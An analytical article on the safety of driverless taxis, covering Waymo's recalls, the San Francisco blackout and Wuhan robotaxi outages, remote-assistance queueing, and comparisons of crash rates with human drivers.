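Engineers soon learn about common hazards, but rare ones are harder to deal with when there are a great many of them. Suppose two hypothetical fleets each have one failure per 100,000 miles. Fleet A's failures come from ten kinds of hazard, each causing one failure per million miles. Fleet B's come from 10,000 kinds, each causing one failure per billion miles. In both fleets, engineers fix each kind perfectly as soon as it first appears.

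After 100 million miles, Fleet A's engineers have almost certainly seen all ten kinds of failure, and failures have practically stopped. Fleet B's engineers have corrected about 950 kinds, but their fleet's failure rate has fallen by less than 10%. After a billion miles, Fleet B's failure rate is still 37% of the original.

Real hazards differ in how rare they are. Koopman mentions flood water, closed construction zones, tense police scenes and, as a hypothetical, a child on a sled in a crosswalk. Suppose the number of kinds that occur more often than λ times per mile grows in proportion to λ^(−c) as λ gets smaller, with c between 0 and 1. This is a heavy tail, in which rarer hazards are so numerous that together they make up a large share of the danger. After E miles, engineers have probably met and corrected the kinds that occur more than about once in E miles. Adding up the frequencies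 of the rest gives

remaining failure rate ∝ E^(−(1−c)).

The exponent b is therefore 1 − c, which is always below 1. If c is 0.6, a tenfold increase in miles to date cuts the rate to 40% of its old value. E means miles to date, but the result also holds for yearly miles if the fleet grows by a constant percentage each year. Yearly harm would then grow even with perfect correction at the first sign of trouble. If the number of kinds is finite, the rate will eventually fall much faster, but this may happen only after an enormous mileage.

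This could help explain why estimates of b for driverless cars are below 1, but it can't be the main reason for Waymo's injury crashes. Most of the recent increase in those crashes came from rear-end collisions, which are common. Heavy tails matter more for unusual situations, where a fault can stay hidden for years.

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a way to judge how much remains undiscovered:

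chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total events.

Suppose a kind of event makes up a small share p of all events. The chance that it hasn't appeared after N events is about exp(−Np), so the chance that it hasn't appeared but comes next is about p × exp(−Np). The chance that it has appeared exactly once is about Np × exp(−Np), which is N times as large. Adding these chances over all kinds shows that the chance of the next event being a new kind is about the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by N, which gives the rule.

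Suppose Fleet B's engineers recorded 1,000 failures and corrected none of them. About 905 kinds would have appeared exactly once, so the next failure would have about a 90% chance of being a new kind. In Fleet A, each kind would have appeared about 100 times, so the estimated chance of a new kind would be zero.

The answer depends on how finely engineers sort events into kinds, since they might count flooded roads as one kind or twenty. The rule also assumes that the next miles will resemble the past ones, so it can't predict what a fleet will encounter in a new city. It also doesn't estimate how severe the unseen events will be.

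### The school-bus recall

Waymo's recalls show how fleet-wide correction works. In December 2025, the company filed one for cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, when children might be crossing. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all 3,067 of its driverless-capable vehicles had the fault.

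A software update dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September, introduced the fault by changing how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, some cars wrongly concluded that they were in the bus's way and moved on to clear the path.

Waymo traces the first known case to September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events, and installed a correction in every car between November 5 and 17. By then police had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone. The fleet drove two million miles a week, so this was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 vehicles. At that size, a similar fault corrected after the same delay would produce about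 60 citations.

Waymo believed that the correction had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more violations in November, some of which may have involved cars still waiting for the update.

That explanation can't apply to later cases. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that an agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had behaved more cautiously than in the autumn, but the outcome was the same. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*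 describes another violation in Austin on March 25.

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concludes that the recall did not fully fix the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) both report Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March. But police don't cite every violation, and the September 22 case led to no citation.

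The update could have reduced the violation rate even though most violations came after it. Waymo drove perhaps 18 million miles between mid-September and November 17, 2025, and about 100 million in the first half of 2026 alone. With that much more driving, slightly more than half of the violations could have come after the update even if it had cut violations per mile by 80%. The update may have removed one cause while others remained, and those had more chances to produce violations as mileage grew.

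### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo responded to a flooding failure by limiting where its cars could drive before it could fix how they handled deep water. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Its recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and the company was still developing a permanent fix when NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) was filed in May.

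Despite the limits, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on May 20, and Waymo halted service there and in three Texas cities, as TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports. San Antonio's service had been on hold since April. An Atlanta passenger told AJC (2026) that her Waymo got stuck in water three times on one trip, once after entering a flooded road at normal speed.

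These restrictions reduce how often cars meet a hazard, but don't make them better at handling it. They also depend on predicting where the hazard will appear. The AJC asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as from a broken water main, and Waymo didn't answer.

*The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) still described the flood fix as under way in November 2026. Eight days later, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. According to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026), Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. At least two cars still got stuck before it suspended service. These incidents may not be repeats of the recalled fault, which concerned faster roads.

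In April and May 2026, 13 Waymos drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some cars hadn't recognized the closures, and some had prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software in all 3,871 affected vehicles by June 29, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It had begun returning to freeways on June 25.

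By November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and issued another recall over closed lanes, this time without a remedy ready. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. The fleet had grown in the meantime, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

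## What happens when many machines fail at once?

The fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall was present in every car, but the violations happened one at a time, as individual cars met stopped buses. A power cut or a lost network connection can affect a whole fleet on the same evening, so one weakness can stop hundreds of cars at once. When many machines fail together from one shared cause, it is called correlated failure. It can be more harmful than separate failures because a city can work around one stalled car more easily than several hundred.

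### What the machines share

Cars from one company run copies of the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, the next car to meet it probably will too. Aircraft also have this weakness, and flight-control software used across the Boeing 737 MAX fleet contributed to two crashes within five months. The cars also share maps, and a map fault led Apollo Go, the driverless-taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, to suspend operations in Wuhan in August 2024, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

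If the cars rely on the same network to reach the company, they can all lose contact at once. They also share remote assistance, so a working car can get stuck because the staff are busy with other cars. Human drivers face the same blackouts and storms, but they don't all wait for an answer from one office.

### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose two fleets have 3,000 cars each, and each fleet averages one stalled car a day. In Fleet A, the stalls are independent. In Fleet B, all 3,000 cars stall together once every 3,000 days on average, and none stall in between.

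Fleet A has no stalls on about 37% of days and rarely has more than three or four in a day. It would have seven or more in a day only about once in 33 years. Fleet B has an 89% chance of going a year without a stall, so anyone comparing the two records after a year would probably prefer Fleet B.

The difference shows up in the variance, which measures how widely the daily count spreads around its average. Let N be the number of cars, p the chance that a given car stalls on a given day, and c the correlation between any two cars, which is 0 if their stalls are independent and 1 if they always stall together. Each car contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of cars contributes c × p(1 − p). The sum is

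variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)c].

The variance is about 1 for Fleet A, where c is 0, and about 3,000 for Fleet B, where c is 1. The average, Np, does not depend on c.

The table shows the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, for fleets of different sizes with p fixed at one in 3,000. If every shared fault stops the whole fleet, c is roughly the share of a car's stalls that come from shared faults, so c = 0.1 means about one stall in ten.

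| Cars | Average stalls per day | Standard deviation, c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 17 | 55 |
| 30,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 173 | 548 |

When cars stall independently, a fleet ten times as large has only about three times the day-to-day spread in the number of stalls, so the daily count becomes steadier relative to its average. But if stalls are even modestly correlated, the spread grows about as fast as the fleet, and adding cars doesn't make the count relatively steadier.

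Three thousand stalls in one night probably do more total harm than 3,000 stalls spread over eight years. Tow trucks run out, stalled cars trap other traffic, and an ambulance that could have driven around one car meets another on the next street. If, for illustration, harm grows with the square of the number of cars stalled at once, the expected harm per day is the variance plus the square of the average, which is about 2 units for Fleet A and 3,000 for Fleet B. Fleet B would then do 1,500 times as much harm with the same number of cars and the same failure rate.

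### The San Francisco blackout

Something close to Fleet B's bad day happened in San Francisco on Saturday, December 20, 2025. It began with a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation. According to PG&E, the significant outage started at 1:09 p.m. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that it peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city.

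Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the cars had no notable trouble during the first few hours of a power outage. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars remained stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and instructed its cars to park or return to their depots.

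Accounts of how many cars stalled differ by a factor of about two. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports more than 1,500 robotaxis. Waymo's filing reports only 829 cars in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., but 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help. Some cars must have stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco points out, and the authority seems to have counted stops as cars.

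Waymo's count of 1,593 stops includes cars that heavy traffic or other drivers held up, so even that count doesn't measure the blockage exactly. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, and SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The worst consequences were for people who weren't using Waymo. According to SFCTA, at least three of its cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo's phone support and remote assistance were both overloaded, so people trying to clear the streets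 couldn't reach staff who could move the cars.

If a Waymo car delays an ambulance without touching anything, it has not crashed, so Waymo doesn't have to report the delay under the Standing General Order. The delay also doesn't raise the injury-crash rate, even if a patient dies. The crash rates that make driverless cars look safe therefore leave out the kind of harm most likely to grow when many cars stop at once.

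Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, emphasizes that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. The crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but long waits at even a few percent of them would have been enough to block intersections around the city.

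Koopman told Fortune that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars, because Waymo couldn't handle so many requests at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo's staff later explained that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The company maintained in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. But at a city hearing in March 2026, Sam Cooper, its program manager for incident response, said of the delays in answering first responders, "Absolutely we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

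### Why waiting times shoot up

Remote assistance is a queue, and queues behave badly near capacity. Imagine one agent who can answer μ requests an hour, with λ requests arriving at random times. Let W be the average time from a request to the end of the answer. If λ requests arrive each hour and each stays for W hours, then λW of them are in the system at any moment. A new request must wait for those and then for its own answer, and each answer takes 1/μ hours, so

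W = (λW + 1) / μ, which gives W = 1 / (μ − λ).

The wait grows without limit as demand approaches capacity, because the formula divides by the gap between them. If answers take 30 seconds on average, the agent can handle 120 an hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Average wait before the agent responds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 96 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
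| 114 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 1 hour |

If every car asks for help equally often, nearly doubling the fleet moves this agent from the top row to the bottom row. The number of requests nearly doubles, but the total time cars spend waiting grows more than 200-fold.

A large team copes better, because a new request can go to whichever agent is free. With 70 agents and the same 30-second answers, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about one second at 90% of capacity, five seconds at 95% and 39 seconds at 99%. But the company gets little warning, because waits hardly change until the team is nearly at capacity. Once requests exceed capacity, the backlog keeps growing.

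Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time to help its fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). If each answer took a minute, they could help every car about once every 43 minutes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an inquiry into seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff have to help, so outsiders can't judge whether Waymo's agents have much capacity to spare.

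A blackout makes every car in the area request help more often. Suppose 20 agents each need a minute per answer, and each car drives for 20 minutes between requests. With 400 cars, the agents can barely keep up. With 800, each car gets an answer only once every 40 minutes and spends 19 of those minutes waiting, so about 380 cars are standing still at any moment. With 1,600, about 1,180 are standing still. Doubling the fleet from 800 to 1,600 cars therefore roughly triples the number standing still, whereas that number would only double if the company also doubled its agents.

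Real queues can be worse than this. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suggests that a company that sorts and assigns requests poorly can suffer spiraling delays, beyond those a staff shortage would cause. Smith also noticed that some of the Waymos were blocking others. Clearing such a jam means freeing particular cars in the right order, which is hard if the software and staff treat each car as a separate case.

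### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, three months after the San Francisco incident, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, and police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Unlike the cars in San Francisco, which could reach staff but had to wait, these cars may have been unable to reach anyone. Chinese media put the number of stalled cars at more than 100, although one later account gives 80 to 100.

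In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger who spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes. His car stopped on an elevated ring road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the fast traffic. After about half an hour, he heard a recorded message citing a "network issue". Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other drivers had run into the back of some stalled cars.

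Nobody has publicly established the cause. The police's preliminary finding was a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that communication with the cloud failed and the cars then stopped where they were, as their safety strategy required, but it names no official source. As of early September, Baidu had published neither the cause nor the details of its remedy.

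If the lost connection was the cause, each car stopped as its designers intended. Stopping is a reasonable response for one car on a quiet street, but a poor one for a hundred cars on ring roads at the same time. Testing cars one by one might never reveal this problem.

### China's pause on new permits

The Chinese government responded by suspending new permits for Level 4 cars across the industry in April, which prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, adds that officials asked cities with driverless cars to review their safety. Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running but could not expand, even though the failure was in the cars of their rival Baidu.

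The pause is over in practice. After the safety review finished in late June, some cities gradually began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced a permit to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

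Service in Wuhan has recovered more slowly. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that people could again book Apollo Go cars in three districts in early August, though some users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. In November local officials still said the service was running road tests to prepare for a phased return to commercial operation, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). The article also notes that service had resumed in some areas, so the return is partial at best.

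### Limiting the number that fail together

A company can stage an update by sending it to a small part of its fleet first. If the update makes cars stall every few hours, engineers will find out before most cars have it. Staging works less well for rare faults. If Waymo had first sent the update that caused the school-bus fault to 5% of its fleet, it would have waited an average of 12 weeks for the first citation. Staging every update also delays fixes, which leaves some cars running with known faults for longer.

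Varied software would limit how many cars one fault can stop. If Fleet B ran three unrelated systems, each on 1,000 cars, a shared fault would stop 1,000 cars about once every 1,000 days instead of 3,000 cars every 3,000 days. The average would still be one stalled car a day, but if harm grows with the square of the number stalled, expected harm would fall by two thirds. Truly unrelated systems are hard to build, however. Engineers who work from the same requirements can make the same mistakes, and three different programs may still depend on one mobile network. The company would also have to test and correct three systems, each with a third of the driving experience.

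Stopping in better places reduces the harm from each stall but doesn't make stalls rarer. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars usually pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. Smith wants SAE International's definitions to set a minimum standard for where a car may stop. He argues that a system that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, might belong in Level 3. China has drafted a mandatory national standard that would require cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with their onboard systems. But in a gridlocked city, several hundred cars may not all find somewhere to pull over.

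Spare staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the March hearing, urged Waymo there to expand its staff and to be able to call on many more people in an emergency. But most of them would have little to do on ordinary days. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to set rules for how companies use remote assistance.

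Waymo has concentrated on reducing the number of requests its cars send to staff. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars treat dark signals there as part of a wider outage and cross with fewer checks. An alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. These changes address the cause of the December backlog, but they also remove some human checks. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, every car may now repeat the mistake without a human check.

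Taking cars off the road early works whatever the cause, provided that the company can still communicate with them. In the example with 20 agents, parking half of the 800 cars would almost eliminate the queue. On December 20, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and by then many cars were stuck in traffic. Koopman worries about an earthquake, which could damage roads, cut power and disable phone networks at the same time, just when emergency crews most need clear streets. Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor, have proposed that regulators require companies to rehearse such emergencies. A rehearsal could reveal a shared weakness that had not appeared in millions of miles of ordinary driving.

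## Does total harm fall when machines replace people?

Driverless cars cause more crashes in total as they drive more, but they also take over trips on which people would have crashed. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million rider-only miles. The company estimates that human drivers in the same places would have had 3.77. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 injury crashes instead of about 1,023, which is 841 fewer, or a reduction of 82%.

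Waymo estimates that it prevents a serious-injury crash about every eight days at its rate of four million miles a week. Almost half of the avoided injury crashes are collisions between vehicles at intersections, of which Waymo had 15 compared with an expected 404. It had 88 rear-end crashes compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only about half.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

The estimate of 3.77 is Waymo's human benchmark. It comes from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates, covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crashes are counted regardless of fault for both human drivers and Waymo, so a crash in which someone hits a Waymo from behind counts against Waymo.

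Waymo then makes two adjustments that raise the human rate. An estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo increases the recorded rate by about 47%. Taxis also spend more time in dense districts, where crashes are more common, so Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo (2025) reports that in data through July 2024 this weighting raised the benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84.

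Both adjustments are reasonable, but both favor Waymo, so it is worth checking how much of the result depends on them.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Also without weighting by location (if it still adds 29%) | 1.99 | 66% |

The comparison in the lower rows is biased against Waymo because Waymo's count includes alleged injuries that police may never have recorded. Even so, Waymo's rate is a third of the human rate.

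San Francisco accounted for 30% of Waymo's miles but 59% of the avoided crashes, because the human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Without San Francisco, the reduction is 73%. The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day, since the traffic counts are yearly averages. Human drivers crash more often late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the benchmark is too low.

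The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This is the right comparison for a small fleet because its cars seldom hit each other. Nationally, human drivers have 3.3 crashed vehicles but only 1.9 crashes per million miles, so comparing Waymo with the lower number would make it look nearly twice as bad as it is.

It also means that the number of crashes avoided per mile driven by machines must fall as machines become common. If replacing one driver with a machine would prevent a two-car crash, replacing the other driver as well prevents no additional crash. At the national rates, a perfect machine could avoid up to 3.3 crashes per million miles while such machines were rare, but replacing every driver in the country would avoid an average of 1.9 per million miles.

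### The insurance institute's study

IIHS tested Waymo's safety claims with a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with the 1,692 crash reports that companies filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, so they covered only 977 separate incidents. The researchers removed 239 incidents that occurred off public roads or while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also removed two with no usable description, which left 736.

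Most of these would have been too minor to appear in police records if a human had been driving. The researchers read every description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. They did this instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and had no human driver in 64 of the 89.

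Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%) below the human rate of 4.06.

| | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
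| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin's result means very little because it compares only two Waymo crashes with the 1.9 expected of human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

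The San Francisco results are harder to explain. Teoh and colleagues found a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes, while Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from counting different kinds of crashes, since the IIHS data show a 76% reduction in injury crashes there. Geography probably accounts for much of the rest. Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city, but the human crash rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, where driving may be less hazardous.

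The overall 68% reduction weights the cities by where people drive, but Waymo's miles were distributed differently. Weighting the human rates by where and when Waymo drove gives 69%, which is almost the same. The researchers' judgment about what people would report affects the result more, but they cautiously counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Counting only the 25 definite cases would give a reduction of 88%.

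Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its cars ran into the back of another car 91% less often, based on only two crashes. They were hit from behind 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. They crashed with cyclists slightly more often than human drivers did, but there were only three such crashes.

### Monitoring a larger fleet

The method worked for 736 crashes, but Teoh and colleagues consider it unsustainable as fleets grow. Someone has to find duplicate reports by hand and read descriptions that companies have partly blacked out. Mileage data are available only because Waymo chooses to publish them. IIHS president David Harkey accepts that Waymo's cars are safer on a limited scale, but says the federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

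Teoh and colleagues want one record per crash, a note of who or what was driving just before impact, the injury scale that police use, and monthly mileage for each location.

A language model can do some of the reading. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used one to sort 2,450 incidents from every company that files reports. The crash types it assigned matched the structured data 74% of the time. But the companies write the descriptions, and the model's classifications tended to follow their accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these. A faster system that relies on the same descriptions could have the same bias.

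### Objections to the comparison

Nearly all the evidence on crash rates concerns Waymo. Cruise had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data, but nobody can calculate a rate without its mileage. Jang instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two are equally common. The pattern was similar when Waymo was excluded, but with a wide margin of error. This suggests that other companies' cars also rarely hit the vehicle ahead, though it doesn't show that they crash less often overall.

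Another complaint is that beating the average driver is too easy, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* calls human performance an "unlivable standard". Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, takes the opposite view in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

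Net harm depends on how a driverless taxi compares with whoever would otherwise have been driving. That includes drunk drivers if the taxi takes some of them home, and it may include professional drivers with better records than average. Waymo says no public data is good enough to compare its cars with taxi drivers or with sober drivers alone.

Even if impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers caused two thirds of human injury crashes while driving almost none of the miles, all other drivers would still have about 1.26 injury crashes per million miles, nearly twice Waymo's rate.

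Waymo's cars had far fewer insurance claims than human-driven cars, and little of the difference comes from comparing them with older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with only the newest cars, many of which can brake automatically, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

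A more serious limit is that the comparisons cover only surface streets in cities with little snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The study couldn't match mileage by speed limit, so slower roads may explain some of Waymo's advantage. The results also don't show how a driverless car would compare with people on a rural highway or in a blizzard.

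Waymo's cars also often have nobody inside to injure. About half of the driverless cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues compared were empty. Jang found injuries in 14% of crashes with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied driverless car, and 66% of those with a human driver. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes to empty cars.

If Waymo's empty cars had carried people and had injuries as often as its occupied cars, its injury-crash rate would be roughly 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. The air bag crash rate, which empty seats don't affect, is 82% below its own benchmark.

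### The replacement threshold

All these comparisons assume that each mile a machine drives replaces a mile that a person would have driven. Suppose only a share f of the machine miles does so, and the rest would have caused no harm. Then

net injury crashes per million machine miles = 0.67 − f × 3.77.

Total injury crashes fall only if f is greater than 0.67 / 3.77, meaning that more than about 18% of Waymo's miles replace human driving. With the lower human benchmarks of 2.56 and 1.99, the threshold rises to 26% and 34%. The threshold also varies by city, from 10% in San Francisco to 35% in Los Angeles, based on Waymo's figures.

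Waymo argues that it could increase total crashes only if it raised overall driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. But the net effect depends on the share of Waymo's own miles that are additional. In a city where people drive a billion miles a year, a million additional Waymo miles would raise total driving by only 0.1% but would add 0.67 injury crashes.

The threshold also applies to each stage of growth separately. If a company's first 100 million miles mostly replace human driving and its next 100 million are mostly new trips, total harm falls at first and then rises. The average over all 200 million miles could hide this. New trips may become more common as driverless rides get cheaper and more convenient, so a replacement rate that is high today may fall later.

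### Empty miles

A taxi drives more miles than its passengers travel, because it also has to reach them and wait for the next request. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim examined the 86.3 million miles that Waymo reported to California's regulator from August 2023 through December 2025. Cars carried a passenger for 54% of those miles. The monthly share rose from 36% at the start and leveled off at 55–57% from mid-2025.

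Streetsblog California (2026) quotes the transport writer David Zipper, who argues that empty miles, driven without a passenger, seem to counteract the companies' safety claims. Empty miles do reduce the safety benefit, by an amount that depends on what the ride replaced. Human ride-hail drivers also cover more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, according to earlier research that Abdelhalim cites. Most of the empty Waymo miles therefore replace empty Uber miles when someone takes a Waymo instead of an Uber, but all of them are additional when someone takes a Waymo instead of driving their own car.

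Waymo points to studies in which shared driverless cars reduce total traffic, but so far its riders don't seem to share much. Abdelhalim found that trips averaged about 1.4 passengers throughout the period he studied, which he takes as a sign that people are reluctant to ride with strangers.

### What driverless rides replace

There is little direct evidence on how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have traveled. The closest substitute is a survey of 7,333 human-driven ride-hailing trips in California from 2018 and 2019. UC Davis' *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* reports that about 47% of those trips replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling. Another 5.8% were trips that people would not otherwise have made. That leaves about 47% that could have replaced other driving.

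The table combines these results with the share of empty miles, assuming that 56% of Waymo's miles and 60% of Uber's and Lyft's are driven with a passenger. It also assumes that trips are equally long, that the remaining 47% in the survey were drives in the rider's own car, and that the other trips would have caused no harm.

| How passengers would otherwise have traveled | Human miles replaced per 100 Waymo miles | Change in injury crashes per 100 million Waymo miles |
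|---|---|---|
| All by Uber or Lyft | 93 | −284 |
| All in their own cars | 56 | −144 |
| Half by Uber or Lyft, half as in the survey | 60 | −159 |
| All as in the survey | 26 | −32 |
| No human driving replaced | 0 | +67 |

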